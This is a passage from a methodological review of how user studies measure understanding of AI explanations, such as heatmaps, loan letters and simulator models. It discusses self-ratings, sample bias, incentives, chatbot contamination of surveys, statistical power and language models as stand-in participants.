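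The five ratings in Baer and colleagues' questionnaire, including one of how well people understood the AI, agreed closely with one another, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.83. Averaged over the four groups, none of them correlated with prediction accuracy at more than 0.24. Part of the agreement among the ratings may come from their shared format, since a person who rates generously can give high ratings on all five, so agreement between tests that work in different ways is more convincing.

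The correlations between ratings and accuracy also differed by group, which the averages don't show. They were between 0.28 and 0.43 in the group with fully correct heatmaps and mostly near zero in the others. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are correct, and even then mainly among people who predict well.

There is a simpler explanation for the results in the two groups with the least correct heatmaps. If everyone in a group guesses, their scores differ only by luck, which ratings can't predict. The spread of the scores implies that luck accounted for roughly 15% of the variation with fully correct heatmaps, 33% with heatmaps that were 85% correct, and 70 to 80% in the other two groups. Those two groups therefore had few real differences for the ratings to reflect. The 85% group is stronger evidence against ratings, because its members did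 differ in how well they predicted, yet most of the ratings barely reflected those differences. With about 50 people in a group, though, each correlation could be off by almost 0.3 in either direction.

The same problem affects an older result. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts had mattered more to an image classifier. They were right 52% of the time, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. But with scores so close to 50%, most of the right answers could have been guesses, so people had hardly any knowledge on which to base their confidence.

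Of the people who saw heatmaps that were 55% correct, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, even though the group's predictions were little better than chance. Of those who saw fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed.

How well a self-rating agrees with a test may also depend on its wording. Buschmeier and colleagues expect people to misjudge their comprehension more often than their enabledness (knowing how to do something). If so, ratings of "I can predict how the model will behave" should agree with a test better than ratings of "I understand how the model works". Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, used versions of both statements but averaged the answers, which hides any difference between the two.

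### When tests disagree about explanations

A researcher choosing between explanation methods needs the tests to agree on which method is better, even if they disagree on which people understood. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of making heatmaps for an image classifier. Grad-CAM shades regions in warm and cold colours, LIME cuts out patches, and Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges. The 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, each saw only one kind of heatmap.

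For each of 12 image categories, participants saw three pictures with their heatmaps. They estimated what percentage of that category the classifier gets right and predicted which of six more pictures it would label correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust. The researchers also scored the heatmaps on seven computed metrics, including faithfulness to the model, simplicity, and stability when the picture changes slightly.

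| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed metrics on which it scored best, of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The ratings did not differ significantly, but Grad-CAM did best on the two proxy tasks and Guided Backpropagation did best on most of the computed metrics. A researcher could therefore have recommended either method, or called it a tie, depending on the measure. Buçinca and co-authors had compared proxy tasks with decisions and raised a similar worry about tests that all involve people.

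The evidence for this disagreement is limited. Grad-CAM's advantage was small, and for single pictures, its lead over Guided Backpropagation was not statistically significant. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also lay over a clearly visible photograph, while Guided Backpropagation's had no picture behind them. Although the original photograph appeared above every heatmap, matching the heatmap to the photograph took less work with Grad-CAM. These comparisons are also between the averages of three groups, so they don't show that satisfied individuals did worse.

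After the instructions and two examples, 96% of participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the heatmaps to evaluate a classifier. But all three groups then did poorly, getting 37 to 40% of their predictions about single pictures wrong. Random guessing would have got 50% wrong.

Computed metrics were an unreliable substitute for testing people. Kares and colleagues expected stable heatmaps to help, but in two of the three groups people estimated the classifier's accuracy better when the heatmaps were less stable. With only 12 categories, a few unusual ones could have produced this result. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, where only correctness varied, large losses of correctness reduced people's accuracy. A metric can therefore detect differences that matter to people, but the differences between real methods may be too small to show in a test, or too hard to separate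 from the effects of how the heatmaps look.

Results also depend on whether a task is about the AI. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, found benefits less often in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI. A researcher who pooled the two kinds of task would underestimate how much heatmaps help people with questions about the AI.

### One score or a profile

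The reading study combined its four comprehension tests into one score. That is reasonable when the tests agree closely, because the average is less affected by luck than any one test and loses little information. The tests of AI explanations agree less. In the credit card study by Xuan and colleagues, a single score over all ten questions would have been about 44% for people who saw the contribution chart. That score would have hidden how much better they did on the questions the chart answered than on those it left open.

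Averaging raw percentages also treats unlike scores as alike. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a deliberately flawed model that predicted bicycle rentals. Participants answered about 48% of the questions on how the model worked correctly, and about 33% of those on where it went wrong. The questions on how it worked had five options and those on its errors had six, so guessers would score 20% and 17%. A common correction puts both scores on the same scale:

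corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

On a scale where 0% means guessing and 100% means every answer is right, the results are about 35% and 20%. The participants also predicted actual rentals more accurately than the model did, with an average error of 99 bicycles instead of 121. But one of the model's faults was that it predicted higher demand in high winds, which people could correct from their own experience of cycling. A combined score would therefore have mixed knowledge of cycling with knowledge of the model.

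A profile, which reports each ability separately, avoids these problems but needs more questions. Waterschoot and Tintarev asked 271 people about a system that recommends restaurants to groups. Each person answered two forward simulation questions, two about counterfactuals and two about whether a recommendation was wrong. Overall scores did not improve with more detailed explanations, but they did depend on the rule the system used to combine the group's ratings. After a later analysis, the researchers saw value in examining the tasks separately. Two questions per task can work for a large group but are too few for one person, since someone who guesses gets both yes-or-no questions about errors right a quarter of the time.

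With a pass mark of 80%, a lender that has time for 20 two-choice questions can either test one ability and pass almost no guessers, or test four abilities with five questions each and pass 19% of guessers on each one. Using more measures also makes chance findings more likely. If a researcher compares two equally good letters on five independent measures, there is a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one difference will look significant at the 5% level.

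A short profile of scores is a sensible compromise. The tester decides beforehand which one or two abilities the person will need, devotes most of the questions to them, and reports each score beside the score expected from guessing. If several people take the tests, the tester should also report how many passed both, because two averages can't show whether the same people did well on each.

Suppose A gets five of five points for explaining the letter, predicts nine of ten decisions correctly because only one of the applicants has missed a payment, and recognises none of five questions that the letter leaves open. The total is 14 of 20, or 70%, which looks like a fair grasp of the model. The lender would need to see the zero separately to be warned about A's promise to the sister.

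## Who took the tests, and had they reason to try?

The lender's customers differ in age, schooling and first language, and all want a loan. Most participants in studies of AI explanations are online workers or students, and many are paid the same whether or not they understand the explanation. Before relying on a study, the lender has to judge whether its customers would do about as well as the participants did.

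### Crowd workers, students and a few experts

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 papers from 2012 to mid-2022 that asked people about AI explanations. For 217 of these papers, the table shows which users the paper was about.

| Intended users | Papers | Share of the 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people only | 152 | 69% |
| Technical experts only, such as programmers | 23 | 10% |
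| Lay people and technical experts | 19 | 9% |
| Domain experts only, such as doctors or lawyers | 14 | 6% |
| Domain experts and technical experts | 9 | 4% |

Only about one paper in ten was about the doctors, lawyers or loan officers who would use an explanation at work. Classifying participants as lay people also often relies on an assumption. Peters and Carman counted crowd workers and students as lay people if the paper said nothing more about them, and in 107 of the 152 papers with only lay participants, they found no sign that the researchers had asked about technical background. When Baer and colleagues asked 200 people in the UK and US, recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, 66 reported a technical background. The researchers also required at least a bachelor's degree, which would have excluded many of the lender's customers.

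### Conclusions about everyone

Peters and Carman (2024) reviewed 206 papers in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* to examine where participants came from. They started from the same database search as the first review, so the two largely describe the same studies. About 29% of the papers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and 9% through Prolific.

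Almost half of the papers (99) did not report their participants' country or region. Of the other 107, 87 had participants only from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. Nine had participants only from other countries, and 11 had participants from both groups. Participants came from the United States in 53 papers, from the United Kingdom in 13 and from Germany in 12.

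A narrow sample does little harm if researchers limit their conclusions to the people they studied. Peters and Carman checked whether each paper did this ("our participants preferred") or made claims about people in general ("users prefer"). Of the 107 papers, 75 made at least one general claim, and 63 of those 75 had only Western participants. Papers with general claims did not have participants from significantly more countries than the rest.

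The method is strict, since one unqualified sentence puts a paper in the general group even if the rest are careful. Some researchers probably meant "users prefer" as shorthand, but a lender that reads only the abstract will see the shorthand. Researchers could avoid the problem by writing "participants preferred".

It is less clear how much the narrow samples distort the results. Peters and Carman cite psychological studies in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs or character, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China referred more to roles, social norms and circumstances. If the same holds for AI, some customers might prefer "the model is confident that you are a risk", and others "lending rules require 1,000 euros a month after debts". None of the 206 papers compared people's responses to the two kinds of explanation, and Peters and Carman acknowledge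 that the data to settle the question are missing. They also warn against treating whole countries as one type. Even a clear difference in preference would not show whether people understood one kind of explanation better.

### The same robots, with and without training in AI

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence about technical training. It compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 Mechanical Turk workers who reported no knowledge of AI or programming. All participants lived in the United States and were 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education.

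Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots used the same decision-making program and made identical moves, so they differed only in the commentary shown with each move.

- Robot A gave a reason in ordinary sentences.
- Robot B announced the move, for example "I will move right".
- Robot C displayed numbers without labels. These were the program's estimates of how good each available action was.

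Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed, and explained their rankings. Both groups found C the hardest to understand, but the students still ranked it above B for intelligence. The crowd workers had no clear preference on intelligence, although they ranked B above C on the other four qualities.

The written comments suggest that the two groups were impressed by the numbers for different reasons. Many students took them as a sign of an algorithm and expected to use them to find faults, even though the numbers didn't show why one action was better than another. Some crowd workers treated their own confusion as evidence of the robot's intelligence. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". The crowd workers also liked B's plain announcements because they confirmed that the robot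 was doing what it was supposed to do, but students complained that B explained nothing.

These are opinions about explanations, and nobody took a test of understanding. The difference matters because Robot A, the overall favourite, gave the explanations least directly connected to the program's decisions. A language-translation model wrote its sentences, which described what a person might have been thinking while making the same move. The numbers came from the decision process itself, and a few students correctly worked out that the robot always chose the action with the highest number. If a tester had asked how the robots chose their moves, those students would have given a better answer than anyone who repeated A's reasons.

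Ehsan and colleagues also cite a workplace study in which business analysts used an AI system's accuracy score to judge the system as a whole, while data scientists used it to think about which kinds of error the system made. Baer and colleagues report that incorrect explanations reduced accuracy in Katelyn Morrison's bird study, particularly among non-experts. A lender that tests its letter on its own programmers may therefore learn little about how customers will read it.

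### A flat fee or a bonus

With a flat fee, every extra minute spent trying to understand an explanation lowers a person's hourly pay. Ehsan and colleagues paid everyone 10 dollars for about half an hour. Baer and colleagues paid 3 pounds for an expected 20 minutes, or 9 pounds an hour. Half of their participants finished within 12 minutes and 18 seconds, and so earned at least 14.60 pounds an hour. Someone who clicked through in five minutes would have earned 36 pounds an hour.

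Participants have some reason to be careful. Baer and colleagues accepted only people whose earlier work on Prolific had an approval rate of at least 98%, and people want to protect that rate. But that incentive mainly discourages obvious carelessness. Someone who reads everything once, doesn't understand it and guesses would normally still be paid. Baer and colleagues acknowledge they could not fully verify participants' effort.

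A bonus for right answers gives people a reason to try harder, though a small bonus may not be enough. Suppose a test has 20 two-choice questions and pays 10 pence for each right answer. A guesser earns about 1 pound, and someone who has learned the rule well enough to get 18 right earns 1.80 pounds. If learning the rule takes five more minutes, the extra 80 pence is equivalent to 9.60 pounds an hour, barely more than the basic rate. The tester could instead pay 20 pence for each right answer after the tenth. The person with 18 right answers would then earn 1.60 pounds, and a guesser would earn about 18 pence on average.

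In five experiments for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and co-authors had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Task difficulty, explanation difficulty and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. This suggests that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain. But the experiments measured reliance on the AI, so they don't show whether a bonus would raise scores on a test of understanding.

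More effort may not help much when the task is very hard. In Chromik and colleagues' loan experiment, the moderated participants spent much longer exploring the explanations than the crowd workers did but scored hardly any better on the test, though the groups also differed in other ways.

Time limits create a similar problem because they leave people less time to look up answers but also lower the scores of slow readers and people working in a second language. A two-minute limit would be realistic for a loan officer who has two minutes per application, but A can keep the lender's letter for a week and never has to read it that fast.

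It is hard to predict whether A would do better or worse than a paid participant. A needs the loan and may read the letter several times, or may get upset at the word "refused" and stop reading. A patient with a frightening diagnosis might react in either way too. Low-stakes studies could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well people understand explanations when the result matters to them.

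### Dropping people who fail the checks

Researchers try to remove careless participants with attention checks and comprehension checks. An attention check contains an instruction or trap that anyone reading should notice, such as the invented attribute in Mindlin and colleagues' study. A comprehension check tests whether people have understood the task.

Suppose 60 of 100 customers read the lender's letter carefully and score 80% on a test, while the other 40 skim it, guess and score 50%. The average is 68%. If a check removes 30 of the guessers and, by mistake, five of the careful readers, the average of the remaining 65 is about 75%. The 75% figure is better if the lender wants to know how well people understand the letter when they read it. The 68% figure is better if it wants to know how many customers will understand the letter they receive in the post, because real customers also skim.

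Exclusions are more harmful if the check depends on the explanation being tested. For example, the lender might compare two letters and drop everyone who fails practice questions about the letter they received.

| | Clear letter | Confusing letter |
|---|---|---|
| People who pass the practice questions | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Average test score of those who pass | 85% | 85% |
| Average test score of those who fail | 55% | 55% |
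| Average test score of all 100 | 79% | 67% |

If the lender analyses only the people who passed, it excludes those who were confused by the confusing letter. The difference of 12 percentage points then disappears, and the letters look equally good.

Baer and colleagues avoided this by checking whether people understood the task before assigning them to a group. Excluding those who failed twice couldn't favour one group, because they had not yet seen any of the explanations being compared. Testers who have to exclude people later should report how many they removed from each group and the averages with and without them.

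### When a chatbot takes the test

These checks assume that a careless participant will give careless answers. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and co-authors asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts and estimated from their keystrokes and the style of the text that 33 to 46% had used a language model. In a follow-up study, asking people not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, reduced the estimated use by about half. Those figures date from the first year of widespread chatbot use and apply to a writing task that chatbots do easily, so they are weak evidence of how many people use a chatbot today to predict a model's decisions.

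By 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood had built a program that could complete a whole survey without a person, keeping up a consistent identity and remembering its earlier answers. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, he reports that it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Such checks therefore can't be relied on to keep programs out, though the experiment didn't measure how many participants in real studies are programs.

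Chatbots distort a comparison differently from guessers, because a chatbot may answer well whichever explanation it receives. Suppose people score 75% with the lender's clear letter and 60% with the confusing one, but 30% of the answers in each group come from a chatbot that scores 95% with either. The averages rise to 81% and 70.5%, so both letters look better than they are, and the difference between them shrinks from 15 points to 10.5. Attention checks could make this worse by removing tired people while the chatbot passes.

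Supervising participants, as in an explain-back, also makes it harder for them to skip the reading. But it takes staff time, so studies that need it often have fewer participants.

### What 15 people a group can show

Most researchers don't explain how they chose their sample size. Peters and Carman found no justification in 194 of the 220 papers they reviewed in 2023. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis, which is a calculation of how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

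Baer and colleagues did report one. They assumed that people's scores would be spread evenly between 35% and 95%, which implies a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points (60 ÷ √12). For two groups of n people each, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is then roughly

difference = (1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ n)

The 1.645 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is as large as the one the formula gives. With 50 people per group, that difference is 2.487 × 17.3 × 0.2, or 8.6 percentage points. A two-tailed test, which looks for a difference in either direction, would need a true difference of about 9.7 points for the same power.

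The last column of the table uses a standard deviation of 23.7 points, which Baer and colleagues found among people who saw fully correct heatmaps. It was larger than they had assumed because these participants tended to score either high or close to chance.

| People in each group | Detectable difference if the standard deviation is 17.3 | Detectable difference if it is 23.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15.7 points | 21.5 points |
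| 30 | 11.1 points | 15.2 points |
| 50 | 8.6 points | 11.8 points |
| 100 | 6.1 points | 8.3 points |
| 200 | 4.3 points | 5.9 points |

A researcher needs four times as many people to halve the smallest difference a study can detect. A study that recruits 50 people per group and then excludes 20 from each has the power of a study with 30 per group.

If the clear letter really raises customers' scores by 8.6 points, a study with 15 people per group has less than a 40% chance of finding a significant difference. The studies that do find one will exaggerate the effect, because with so few people a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant. A lender will expect too much of the letter if it reads only those studies, or think it useless if it reads only the rest.

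A confidence interval shows how uncertain a result is. If people given the clear letter score four points higher in a study with 15 people per group, the 95% interval runs from about 9 points worse to 17 points better. It would be correct to report "no significant difference" but wrong to conclude that the letter doesn't help.

Low effort makes a failure to find a difference even harder to interpret. If 30% of each group guess without reading, a true difference of 10 points among those who do read shrinks to 7 points between the group averages. The researcher would then need about twice as many people to detect it (1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2), and a power analysis that doesn't allow for the guessers will underestimate that number.

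To support the claim that two letters are about equally good, the lender has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the data rule it out. If two explanations were equally good, Baer and colleagues would have had an 89% chance of ruling out a drop as large as their 10-point limit with 50 people in each group, but less than a 50% chance with 15.

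## Can a language model take the test in a person's place?

Some researchers openly use chatbots in place of participants, mainly to save money. Suppose the lender has 30 drafts of its letter and wants 50 people to read each one. At the 3 pounds per person that Baer and colleagues paid, 1,500 people would cost 4,500 pounds before fees. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran a prediction test in 24,560 settings with the language model GPT-4o-mini for about 7 dollars.

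A good score from a language model standing in for a person could support the claim that the explanation contains information that helps to predict the AI. It could also support the stronger claim that people would find that information and use it.

### From trained agents to prompted models

In early work, researchers trained small models, or agents, to take the test in a person's place. One agent learns from the AI's outputs and explanations for a set of cases, another learns from the same cases and outputs without the explanations, and both then predict the AI's outputs for new cases. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, credits Danish Pruthi and co-authors with showing in 2022 that such agents' scores correlate strongly with results from people.

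Sun relies on this stronger claim to compare three ways of highlighting text for models that judge, for example, whether evidence supports a claim. Highlighting pairs of phrases helped agents more than highlighting single words or pairs of words in 9 of 12 comparisons. But unlike people, these agents had the same design as the models they predicted, and they saw the highlights for the test cases. Those highlights can reveal the output. If the highlighted pair is "asleep" and "running", an agent can guess that the model found a contradiction. Sun argues that highlights add no information because the words are already in the text, but the choice of words can be informative. Sun recommends follow-up studies with people.

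Valerie Chen, Nari Johnson and colleagues make only the weaker claim in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). They call their trained agents SimEvals and want them to "inform, not replace" studies with people. A researcher with a dozen explanation methods would train an agent on each and recruit people to test only the most promising ones. Training an agent wouldn't help a lender that published its full rule, because the rule obviously contains enough information to predict every decision. The lender would still need to find out whether people can follow it.

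Researchers can skip the training by prompting a language model. In ConSim, the prompt describes the task and includes texts with a classifier's outputs and explanations. The language model then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts that come without explanations. This resembles the forward test that Hase and Bansal gave to students. The explanations are based on concepts. For a classifier that sorts short biographies by profession, they might link "dentist" to a concept described by words such as "teeth". Poché and colleagues also say that language models don't replace real participants, but they cite a 2024 study by Francesco Bombassei De Bona and co-authors in which conclusions drawn from models tended to match those drawn from people.

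### Agents and people on the same tasks

Valerie Chen and colleagues compared their agents with people on three tasks. For the first, predicting a model's output, they used Hase and Bansal's results on the income data. For the other two, they recruited 20 crowd workers for each kind of explanation, gave them 15 practice questions with feedback and tested them on 15 more. In one task, workers said whether a model's output would rise if a particular input rose. In the other, they tried to detect the averaged ages that Harmanpreet Kaur and co-authors had planted in their data. GAM, in the table, is a type of model that adds up a separate effect for each input, so people can inspect the effects directly.

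| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Say whether the output would rise | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Detect the fault in the data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
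| | Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In the first two tasks, the agents had 16 training examples, roughly the number of practice questions the crowd workers got. In the third task, each question came with 1,000 cases, which people saw as scatter plots.

The agents identified the explanations that helped people most, even when these changed from LIME in the second task to SHAP and GAM in the third. They were less reliable on smaller differences. In the third task, LIME raised the agent's score by about nine points over predictions alone, but its benefit for people was not statistically significant. In the second task, the order of the three weaker conditions changed with the number of training examples.

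People scored between 7 and 36 points lower than the agents. The comparison isn't quite fair for the first task, because the agents saw the explanation for each case they had to predict and the students in Hase and Bansal's forward test did not. An agent could also learn to get the answer directly from LIME's estimate of the output.

In the second task, people who saw SHAP scored 41.4%, with a 95% confidence interval that ended below 50%. Some may have assumed that a positive contribution means that raising the value raises the output, a misreading similar to the one in Xuan and colleagues' interviews. An agent that learns from labelled examples doesn't start with that assumption. But the misreading can't fully explain the result, since people who saw only predictions in the third task also scored below 50%, and the difference between SHAP and no explanation was not significant.

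In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. They asked people and language models what answer an explanation implied to a follow-up question, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. On StrategyQA, kappa was 0.50 between people, 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.34 between the older GPT-3 and people. On a second task, about which of two replies a model would prefer, people agreed much less with one another (0.27), and GPT-4 agreed with them about as much as they agreed with one another (0.30).

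GPT-4 could take a person's place by this measure, but the people it matched had answered at least 9 of 11 questions correctly on a qualifying exam, followed explicit rules about when an explanation implies an answer, and could ask the researchers for help. Ordinary users may read less carefully. When Hong and Roth gave students a similar task, explanations improved the students' predictions much less than they improved the predictions of language model judges.

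### Good predictions without the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026 by Poché and a mostly different team, tests whether prompted models use the explanations at all. The team repeated the main ConSim comparisons with new classifiers and added feature attributions and written rationales. Four language models served as simulators, predicting a classifier's outputs in place of a person. The texts included film reviews, news articles and biographies. The classifier had mislabelled half of them, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5 on average.

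In one condition, the simulators received only a description of the task and the names of the categories, without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs, yet they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Because half the cases were classifier errors, even a simulator that matched every correct output would have to match 40% of the errors to reach 0.7 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4). A simulator that has no information about the classifier can still do this if both tend to make the same mistakes, such as taking a physician's biography for a surgeon's, so balancing the cases doesn't rule out high scores from shared mistakes.

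On IMDb film reviews, the simulators mostly gave their own judgments of the reviews. Given only the category names, each simulator chose the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time.

Explanations changed the simulators' scores little. For three of the four simulators, concept-based explanations generally raised scores by one to three percentage points, and written rationales did not reliably raise them. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to do worse with explanations. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept most relevant to dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against "dentist". The simulator's average score was 0.712 with either method. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even where it would disagree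 generally lowered the scores.

The explanations may have added little to the simulators' prior knowledge, or the simulators may not have used the new information. The team favours the second account but presents it as a hypothesis. One piece of evidence for it is that explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and the simulators couldn't rely as much on prior knowledge.

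Using a language model in a person's place could keep the lender from noticing what its letter leaves out. Suppose a model reads A's letter and then correctly predicts that A's sister will be refused. It may have made that prediction because it learned from other texts that lenders dislike missed payments. The lender would then wrongly conclude that the letter had provided this information. To catch this mistake, the lender has to run the same test without the letter.

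### Hidden names and a dummy explanation

ConSim replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1" so that a simulator can no longer answer "surgeon" from its own reading of a biography. It first has to work out which label means surgeon.

Poché and the new team showed that explanations can reveal the category names hidden behind labels like Class_0. They made a dummy explanation whose only concepts were the category names, so it linked Class_0 to the concept "surgeon" without giving any reason why the classifier labels someone a surgeon. When the names were visible, the dummy did no better than no explanation (a difference of 0.2 percentage points). When the names were hidden, it beat the best real method by an average of 2.2 points and no explanation by 13.8. The team ran this comparison with only one simulator and only for concept-based explanations.

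A real explanation can benefit in the same way, since describing a concept with "teeth" and "dentistry" also reveals which label means dentist. This doesn't help people who use the classifier, because they already know what its categories are called. Removing the category names from the explanations wouldn't fully fix this, because synonyms and related words would still reveal the categories.

The team recommends five precautions.

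- Include more cases that the classifier gets wrong, so that scores depend more on knowing the classifier.
- Add a dummy explanation that only reveals the labels, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable scores, and report how large the differences are as well as whether they are significant.
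- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from what it learned in training.

The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step before answering. A larger model might use explanations better, but it would probably also get more answers right without them.

### What a stand-in can rule out

If an explanation doesn't help a stand-in, a researcher may want to drop the explanation without testing it on people. The case for dropping it is most convincing when the stand-in is a trained agent, because training rewards the agent for using anything in the explanation that improves its predictions. When the task was to predict whether an output would rise, SHAP added less than five points to an agent's accuracy even after 1,000 training examples, and it did not help people either.

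If a prompted model doesn't improve when given an explanation, that is weaker evidence against the explanation, because the model may have ignored a good explanation and answered from prior knowledge. A trained agent can also miss what people would notice. A person who sees a heatmap highlighting the snow behind a wolf knows what snow is and can expect the classifier to be wrong about a husky in the snow. A small agent might need many examples to learn this.

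A gain is harder to interpret. If the explanation also beats a dummy, the gain supports the weaker claim that the explanation contains useful information, but people can fail to use information that is plainly there. Valerie Chen and colleagues think that many of the crowd workers, but not all, learned to use LIME in the second task. They could not have used the agent's score of 94.5% to predict how many would.

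One reason for the difference is that a language model receives the whole prompt every time, whereas people choose what to read. In a fact-checking study led by Greta Warren, which Sun includes in the thesis, participants could click to reveal two passages of evidence for each claim. Only 64% of participants opened both for every claim.

The advice to prefer capable simulators therefore suits the weaker claim better than the stronger one. A researcher who wants to know whether an explanation contains any useful information should use the best reader available. To predict how customers will do, the researcher needs a stand-in that skips sentences and misreads charts as often as they do. The researcher can instruct a language model to answer like a hurried customer, but needs scores from real hurried customers to check whether the imitation is accurate.

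The lender could still use a stand-in to narrow down its 30 drafts. It could have the stand-in take the test with each draft, and also with no letter and with a dummy letter that only names the possible decisions, then give the three most promising drafts to 50 people each. It should also give 50 people one of the drafts the stand-in ranked lowest. If they understand that draft as well as the other three, the lender has reason to distrust the ranking and may have thrown out good letters. Testing these four drafts would take 200 participants, instead of 1,500 for all 30.
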